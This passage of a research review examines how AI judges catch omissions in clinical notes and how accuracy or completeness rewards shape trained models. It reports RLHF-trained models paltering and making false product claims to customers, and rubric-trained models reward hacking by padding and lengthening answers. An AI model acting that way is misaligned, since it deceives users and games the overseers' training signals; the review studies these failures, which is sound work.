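Both methods still miss most omissions. The reliability of their flags also depends on how common omissions are. If one note in ten had an omission, about half of the pipeline's flags and about 40% of the prompt's would be correct.

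To find out why listing facts helps, the researchers compared several versions on 131 pairs that they had set aside.

| How the judge worked | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.57 |
| One overall score, with a list of facts in the prompt | 0.63 |
| One overall score, with reasoning | 0.67 |
| One overall score, with the list and reasoning | 0.70 |
| A separate verdict on each fact | 0.79 |

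Giving the judge the list of facts accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.57 to 0.79, and most of the rest comes from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. Reasoning also helped, but even with the list it performed worse than separate verdicts.

How the software combines those verdicts also matters. When one fact out of 38 is missing, the share of facts present drops by less than three percentage points. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. This difference is too small for a reliable cut-off. At the same false-alarm rate, a cut-off on the share of facts present caught 7.6% of the omissions in the set-aside notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

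A long list creates the opposite problem if every missing fact counts as an omission. The researchers also tried a simple method that listed about 62 facts per conversation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them, and it flagged 98.7% of complete notes. This is unsurprising because even a complete note leaves out some of what people said. If each fact had a 6% chance of being absent from a complete note, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 62 would be absent would be 1 − 0.94⁶², or about 98%.

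Listing facts doesn't replace checking for false statements. The share of listed facts that a note contains doesn't fall when the note also includes an invented one, and the pipeline's score separated notes with added or altered content from their twins only 66% of the time. The single prompt separated them 98% of the time.

### Facts stated somewhere else

Neither method reliably detected the removal of a fact's main statement when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a note might no longer record a finding under "examination" but still mention it in the doctor's conclusions. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The prompt flagged four, or 7%, about as often as it flagged complete notes. When a fact was removed entirely, the prompt caught the omission 53% of the time.

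A reader who goes through the whole note can often still find the information, so a judge is arguably right not to flag the omission here. But in 55 of the 61 pairs in the full collection where the note still contained the information, it was under a different heading, where someone who looked only at the relevant section would miss it. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

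The same difficulty could arise with long answers. A judge that looks for a warning would accept one near the end, even if few readers get that far.

### A second model family and real notes

All eight judges ran without reasoning, at settings chosen to keep costs low. When the researchers repeated two of the designs with a Gemini-family model, the difference between omissions and other changes remained, but one ordinary judge became useful. It detected 19% to 21% of omissions with false-alarm rates of 1% to 4%, close to the GPT-based pipeline's results.

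The better result might be due to the model or to reasoning, which the researchers couldn't turn off in the Gemini service. Either way, it limits the paper's claim, because an open question about what is missing can work to some extent with a suitable model. With Gemini, the pipeline still did slightly better than the ordinary judge, with 22.1% detection against 16.5%, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The Gemini version could also partly distinguish notes with a restated fact from complete ones, with a paired discrimination of 0.64, although the pipeline's rule still flagged none of them.

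The advantage also shrank on real notes. The researchers ran the methods on 261 notes from three commercial products. An earlier check had verified an omission in 87 of them. At the methods' original cut-offs, the pipeline flagged 52% of these 87 notes and 22% of the notes that had passed the check, while the prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of the flagged notes that had passed may contain real omissions that the earlier check missed.

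After the researchers chose a new cut-off for the prompt, it detected 32% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best of the eight ordinary judges, with its original cut-off, detected 30% with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Halving the false alarms is worthwhile, but the improvement is much smaller than on the constructed notes. The researchers didn't choose a new cut-off for the pipeline, but its flags were fairly informative. In 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, it identified the same missing fact that the earlier check had found.

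### How independent is the evidence?

Composo designed the pipeline and has a commercial interest in these results. The researchers disclose this and have released the test, the prompts and most of the judges' verdicts, so others can check the work. The paper reports that the judge in Composo's own product performed close to chance on omissions.

A more specific concern is that the pipeline resembles the procedure that produced the test, since both begin with the same model listing the facts in a transcript. The simple 62-fact recipe is evidence against this concern, because it used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, and its scores separated the pairs about as well as the pipeline's. But it still scored notes against facts taken from a transcript, and nobody outside the team has confirmed that doctors would regard the removed facts as real omissions.

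The human checks are limited. One physician, an author who had designed the tests, reviewed 70 items in 58 minutes. Ten of the items were notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which verdict was whose, the physician sided with the pipeline every time. In six of the ten, the pipeline had named the fact that the researchers had removed. That is encouraging, but ten selected disagreements are weak evidence of how often the pipeline is right overall. The only outside clinician graded the severity of 12 findings and didn't review any of the judges' verdicts.

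Severity grades matter because the pipeline flags a note only when it is missing a critical fact. Two models given the written definitions described earlier agreed on severity with a kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.18 for a different pair without them. The pairs also graded different sets of facts, so the definitions may not explain all of the difference. Agreement between models also doesn't show that a doctor would grade the facts the same way, and the physician who regraded some of them often graded them differently.

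### Judging without a source

A question about ibuprofen doesn't come with a transcript to check the answer against, so a model judge, like a human rater, has to identify missing facts without one.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with lists of words that share a meaning, taken from the lexical database WordNet. Some lists were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two valid words removed. Models reviewed each list and named any words to remove or add.

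| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words found | Words added to each correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models were six or seven times as likely to catch a wrong word as to find a missing one. The largest found more missing words, but it also added about five times as many words to lists that needed none.

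Chen and colleagues argue that human reviewers have this difficulty too. Even a reviewer who can always tell whether a given warning belongs in an answer about ibuprofen can't check for one they haven't thought of. If they knew there should be four warnings, they could tell that some were missing, but not which ones.

A stronger model, GPT-5.1, found 57% of the missing synonyms and caught 86% of the wrong ones. In another task, which didn't depend on memory, the prompt gave 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that fit. GPT-5.1 found 64% of the missing words and caught 94% of the wrong ones.

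Those figures overstate how well GPT-5.1 finds errors, because it also changed many correct lists. In the rule task, it added a word to 54% of them and removed one from 64%. Chen and colleagues subtract these false-alarm rates from the detection rates, which leaves 9 percentage points for missing words and 30 for wrong ones. The gap therefore narrows from 31 points to 21. For synonyms it widens from 29 points to 48, because GPT-5.1 added words to 84% of the correct lists.

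The correction is rough because finding a missing word requires naming that exact word, while adding any word to a complete list counts as a false alarm. Some of the added synonyms may also have been valid words that WordNet lacks. Still, a reviewer that proposes additions to most of the complete lists isn't much use for identifying incomplete ones.

### Where would the list come from?

The same approach of listing facts and then checking them can work for an open answer, but it has an extra point of failure. Roughly, the chance of finding an omission is

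chance that the fact is on the judge's list × chance that the judge then notices it is absent

Suppose a judge notices 80% of missing facts when it knows to look for them. If its list of facts to check comes from a transcript and contains 99% of them, it finds 79% of the omissions. If it writes the list from memory and includes only half of them, it finds 40%. Half is realistic for some tasks. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model listed synonyms from memory, it included 51% of the synonyms listed in WordNet.

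Combining several lists has limited benefit. In Chen and colleagues' test, ten attempts by the same model together contained at most 55% of the valid words, along with many wrong ones. When the model tried to filter out the wrong words, the combined list was no better overall than a single attempt.

A judge can also invent requirements. Chen and colleagues asked models to write tests that check whether a computer program does what its description says. The tests by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted only 36% and 44% of correct programs, respectively. In a closer look at a smaller model's tests, most of the bad ones had the wrong expected result. A judge that writes its own list of required facts could similarly mark down an answer for omitting something unnecessary, although programming isn't much like answering a health question.

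For questions like the one about ibuprofen, a search can give the judge a source to check the answer against when none is provided. If the judge has the FDA label, it can list the warnings and find that A lacks three of them. As with Jafari and colleagues' automatic lists, the result depends on whether the search finds the right documents.

### When reasoning closes the gap

Chen and colleagues also compared how well models write a list with how well they judge one word at a time. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.93 for judging words in the rule task but only 0.67 for listing the words that fit. With reasoning, both scores were 0.98. Opus 4.8's list score rose from 0.88 to 0.96 with reasoning, just below its score for judging.

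Reasoning probably helps here because the model can apply the rule to each word in turn before it answers. Even a small model did almost perfectly when it could write the rule as a short program and let a computer produce the list.

Reasoning improved scores less reliably when models wrote program tests, where no simple rule gives the answer. Opus improved from 0.65 to 0.86 but remained below its 0.96 for judging programs. GPT-5.1 fell from 0.56 to 0.48, which could be due to chance. The researchers didn't test reasoning on synonyms, which are arguably closer to an open factual question because the model has to recall the missing items. These results are also for writing lists, and a model that writes better lists won't necessarily be better at reviewing someone else's.

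### Training on an incomplete answer key

An incomplete list can do more harm when developers use it to train another model. Chen and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers so that it gives similar ones more often. A small Qwen model had to supply one word with a given meaning. In half of the training runs, it got a reward if its word was on a list written by the 14-billion-parameter model, and in the other half, the list came from WordNet.

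| Answer key used for training | Synonym task: correct answers | Number task: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57% | 89% |
| Written by a model | 73% | 95% |
| Reference key | 91% | 97% |

Training on the model's key improved the answers, but much less than training on the reference key did. The difference was 18.5 percentage points on the synonym task. This probably overstates the harm of using the model's key, because the reference key and the final marking were both based on WordNet, so valid words missing from WordNet were counted as wrong.

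The number task avoids this problem because a program could work out every correct answer. The model had to give a number that met a condition, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5. The reference key did only 1.9 points better than the model-written key, but the model-written key was also much better here, with 93% of the correct numbers on it. On both tasks, the reference key did better in all six pairs of runs.

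Omissions can't account for all of the loss. The model's synonym key also contained wrong words, and after training, 18% of the answers rewarded under that key were wrong according to WordNet, compared with 4% under the reference key. Chen and colleagues had expected the trained model to stop giving correct words that the model's key left out, but it didn't. They also point out that a developer who had only the incomplete key would see the model's score rise during training and have no sign that it would have learned more from a better key.

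## What do models learn when accuracy or completeness is rewarded?

A judge that overlooks omissions can do more damage when developers use its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. If the judge, whether a person, a program or another model, gives an answer the same score with or without a warning, the reward does not directly train the model to include the warning.

Several of the studies below use a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose the group consists of ibuprofen answers A and B, plus a third answer with six supported claims out of eight. If the reward is precision, A and B both score 1.0 against an average of 0.92, so training reinforces them equally, although A lacks three of the four warnings. If the group were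 just A and B and the reward were weighted recall, B would score about 0.2 above the average and A about 0.2 below it.

### True but misleading answers

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Machine Bullshit* whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models palter, which means misleading people with true statements. RLHF rewards answers that people rate highly. They compared two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after RLHF.

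Their main test was a simulated online shop. The model had information about three products, while the customer could see only the prices and asked for a particular feature. One customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. Before the training, Llama 3 identified the two cleaners with HEPA filters and gave the cheaper one's price, $302. Afterwards, it recommended a $268 cleaner as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised its bagless design. It did not mention that the shop had no information about that cleaner's filter, or that the $302 cleaner definitely had a HEPA filter.

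After training, paltering increased by 57.8% in the shop, by 7.9% in a set of 2,400 other scenarios and by 4.1% on political prompts. Liang and colleagues don't state whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of the trained model's answers, a large improvement. One would expect this if people rate an answer before they can find out what it left out.

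Besides omitting information, the trained model made more false claims. When the available information showed that a product lacked the requested feature, Llama 3 falsely claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% of the time afterwards. A claim checker with access to the product information could catch these false claims.

The figures for paltering are less certain than those for false claims. Another language model, o3-mini, labelled which answers contained it, using a definition that required the omission to be intentional. To test these labels, ten people judged each of 30 answers from the 2,400 scenarios. Agreement among the ten was only 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's labels matched the majority view on 70% of the answers, and on all of those where at least eight people agreed. But the participants saw only the conversation, not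 the background information about the product, so they often couldn't have known what was missing. Another 300 people agreed with the model's paltering labels 92% of the time, but they had read its reasoning first, which Liang and colleagues accept probably influenced them.

They also examined what customers chose. Before training, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 on their measure of how well a purchase turned out. After training, the drop was 0.89, which suggests that paltering became more harmful as well as more common. However, the comparison still depends on o3-mini's labels, and paltering may be most common when none of the products is a good choice.

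### What happened under precision alone

With a metric, unlike a human rater, researchers know in advance what it ignores. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that could combine precision, detail and relevance:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from a reference model, otherwise 0. λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. The researchers tried several combinations and averaged the results over six sets of questions. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's.

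| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

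According to the paper's introduction, a model rewarded only for factuality learns to write much shorter, less detailed answers. The table doesn't show that. When only precision was rewarded, the total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40, but the number of supported claims rose. The T + 1 in the formula may have discouraged very short answers a little, since an answer with one true claim scores only 0.5, but it has little effect beyond about 20 claims.

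A likelier explanation is that the model padded its answers with safe claims, since Chen and colleagues found that it had added true statements that weren't very relevant. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail as well made the padding worse. Precision and the number of supported claims both improved, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers only 37% of the time.

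The relevance reward largely fixed this. *Only Say What You Know* describes the detail and relevance terms as protection against overly short answers, but Chen and colleagues' main model uses no detail reward, so its 23% increase in supported claims must have another cause.

The researchers did see answers lose detail before reinforcement learning, when they had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it on the most precise one. Supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. The ten answers also came from a prompt with examples of step-by-step reasoning, so selecting for precision may not explain the whole drop.

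Llama 3.1 8B judged relevance during training, but the improvement in relevance also appeared when GPT-4o judged the final comparison. The gain was uneven, with the main model winning 65% of comparisons on LongFact, 60% on biographies, and between 47% and 53% on the other four sets. The study had no human raters and didn't compare the answers with a list of reference facts, so it doesn't show whether the trained model left out fewer important facts.

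### A separate reward for missing information

An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), rewarded completeness directly. It trained T5-large, a small and now very old model, to answer ambiguous questions using Wikipedia passages. Annotators marked irrelevant text and factual errors in the model's answers, as well as passage sentences containing information the answers had missed.

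Annotators judged 75% of the answers incomplete. Two annotators marked the same 300 answers and agreed on 85% of them about whether anything was missing. If each had called three-quarters of the answers incomplete at random, they would have agreed on 62.5%, so 85% is well above chance. The task was easier than judging an open answer because annotators had the passages and a human-written answer for comparison. The 85% also doesn't measure agreement on which fact was missing. Of the sentences they marked, 31% contained a missing answer to the question, 42% important background and 27% minor background.

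The annotators also rewrote each answer to correct its faults. Software then ranked other answers to the same question by how closely the passage sentences they drew on matched those used in the corrected version. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict this ranking, and it picked the more complete of two answers 71% of the time. Two other reward models scored relevance and factual accuracy.

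People compared the models' answers to 200 test questions. The model trained on all three rewards gave a more complete answer than a model trained on overall preferences in 19.5% of cases, a less complete one in 9.5%, and tied in the rest. The model trained on all three rewards also made fewer factual errors. The judges came from the same group of workers who had provided the feedback, but these were new human judgements rather than the reward's own scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the completeness reward, because the other model had none of the three rewards.

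In their comparisons, Wu and colleagues either kept the weight on completeness at 0.3 or removed the completeness reward, so the published results don't show the effect of raising or lowering the weight. Removing the reward cut the completeness score from 0.27 to 0.12 and made answers about 8% shorter. The score was 0.07 before reinforcement learning, so the other two rewards had improved completeness slightly by themselves.

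They did vary the weight on relevance, which affected completeness a good deal.

| Weight on relevance | Completeness score | Sentences predicted to be factual | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.23 | 76.0% | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 81.6% | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 86.0% | 110 |

Longer answers scored better on both completeness and accuracy, probably because they took more text from the passages. A model answering from memory can't lengthen its answers as safely. Without the relevance reward, the average length rose to 179 and the completeness score to 0.74, and the model copied a lot of the passages into its answers. The completeness reward encouraged copying as well as better answers, and only the relevance reward limited the copying.

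### Rewarding coverage of a rubric

A rubric can make a completeness reward more specific. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a rubric for every question, marking each point as required or optional. Another model merged the two versions. The coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points that an answer covers. An answer that covers every required point can earn up to 0.2 more for optional points. If the ibuprofen warnings were required and the practical facts optional, A would score 0.20 and B would score 0.83.

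Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, a small 2025 model, on 4,000 prompts with five different rewards. Their measure of accuracy, which they call grounding, is 1 if an answer has no unsupported or contradicted sentences and 0 otherwise. One of the rewards adapts Chen and colleagues' formula, replacing precision with grounding.

The first three columns below show results on FACTS Grounding, a test in which the model answers from a document. Each result averages the verdicts of two judges. The last two columns cover CL-bench, which uses checklists written for each task, and creative writing, where GPT-4.1 compares the model's text with a fixed alternative.

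| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench tasks solved | Creative writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 44% | 60% | 9.5 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Grounding | 81% | 43% | 4.6 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Grounding, detail and relevance | 71% | 55% | 8.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Grounding and rubric | 61% | 72% | 13.8 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Grounding, rubric and relevance | 58% | 75% | 15.4 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
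| Rubric | 25% | 85% | 28.4 | 15.9% | 37.6% |

Here, rewarding accuracy alone did make the model say less, halving the number of factual sentences and lowering coverage by 17 percentage points. A second model's answers became so short within a few training steps that the researchers added a penalty for very short answers. They report the same general pattern for that model, although several of its averages don't match the detailed results in the paper's appendix.

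The paper's main table averages four tests, which exaggerates the loss of coverage for Qwen. Average coverage fell from 46% to 33% when training rewarded only grounding. About 70% of that drop comes from biographies written without a source, where coverage fell from 39% to 4% or 5% after every kind of training, even training on the rubric alone. On two of the other tests, average coverage hardly changed.

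The rubric reward had the opposite effect on grounding, which fell to 25%. This may be because the answers were longer, which gave them more chances to fail an all-or-nothing test. If every sentence were equally and independently likely to be supported, the results would imply a chance of about 92% for the original model and about 95% for the rubric-trained model. This calculation is rough, but Wang and colleagues also say that the share of supported claims changed much less than grounding or coverage did. A reader would still find more unsupported sentences per answer because there were more sentences.

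The all-or-nothing test is also a poor incentive when combined with a rubric. In one of the combined rewards, grounding and coverage each count for half. If an answer has four required points, covering one more raises the reward by 0.1, while adding an unsupported sentence to a fully grounded answer lowers it by 0.5. A model should therefore attempt the point only if it is at least 83% sure. But once an answer contains one unsupported sentence, adding more doesn't lower the reward further, so the model should attempt any point it has a chance of covering.

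The same procedure produced the rubrics for training and testing, so the coverage results aren't an independent check. CL-bench and creative writing are more independent tests, and the combination of grounding, rubric and relevance improved results on both, but by only one percentage point on CL-bench. The gain in creative writing was larger, but it is weak evidence of whether a factual answer leaves out something important. GPT-4.1 may also have been biased toward longer texts.

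Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that adding up points can give the same reward to answers that meet different criteria, as it would to A and B if all ten facts counted equally. Their method instead estimates an answer's quality from the pattern of criteria it meets, giving more weight to those that best separate good answers from bad ones. A small model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher than with standard GRPO across four sets of questions, but the score was itself based on rubric criteria. The method also assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, so a warning about kidney disease could have little influence if the answers that include it aren't better in other ways.

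### Length as a stand-in for completeness

A longer answer can cover more of the points on a rubric, so a model may learn to write more instead of choosing more carefully what to include. This concern predates rubric rewards, and *A Long Way to Go* (2023) investigated how length correlates with reward in training from human feedback.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines models trained on incomplete rubrics. As training progressed, answers became much longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria that require something to be present, but not more of those that require something, such as an error, to be absent. The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, which the researchers hadn't used in training.

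The error rate may not have risen with the number of incorrect claims, since the total number of claims rose too. But a rubric that only rewards content does little to discourage doubtful statements. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a more accurate judge alone can't solve this, because the rubric may have no criterion for the mistake.

Rubric rewards don't always lead to longer answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a model on 402 prompts that test how well it follows complex instructions, with about seven criteria each. On 81 prompts held back for testing, the number of answers meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30, while average length fell by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens (words or parts of words). Answers written during training showed no clear trend in length. Instructions can call for brevity, for example by setting a word limit,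 but factual questions usually don't, so the result may not carry over to them.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* combines a reward based on a checklist of facts with a penalty for excessive length to try to prevent padding. The penalty discourages repetition, but by itself it treats a warning about kidney disease like any other sentence. Whether the model keeps the warning depends on whether the checklist includes it and how much weight it gets in the reward.

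### Facts that the model never mentions

Even with a perfect rubric, a model may not learn to include a missing fact. GRPO scores answers relative to one another, so if none of them includes a needed warning about kidney disease, they all lose the same number of points and their relative scores don't change. Training doesn't reward adding the warning until one of the model's answers happens to include it.

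Wang and colleagues had the model write eight answers to each question. If the model mentions kidney disease in one answer out of 100, the chance that at least one of the eight mentions it is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. With four answers, which Chen and colleagues used, the chance is about 4%. Reinforcement learning should therefore work better for warnings that a model gives inconsistently than for those it almost never gives.

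Developers can get around this by first training the model on example answers that contain the warning. Chen and colleagues trained on examples first, but they chose them for precision alone, taking the most precise of ten candidates even if it left out a warning.
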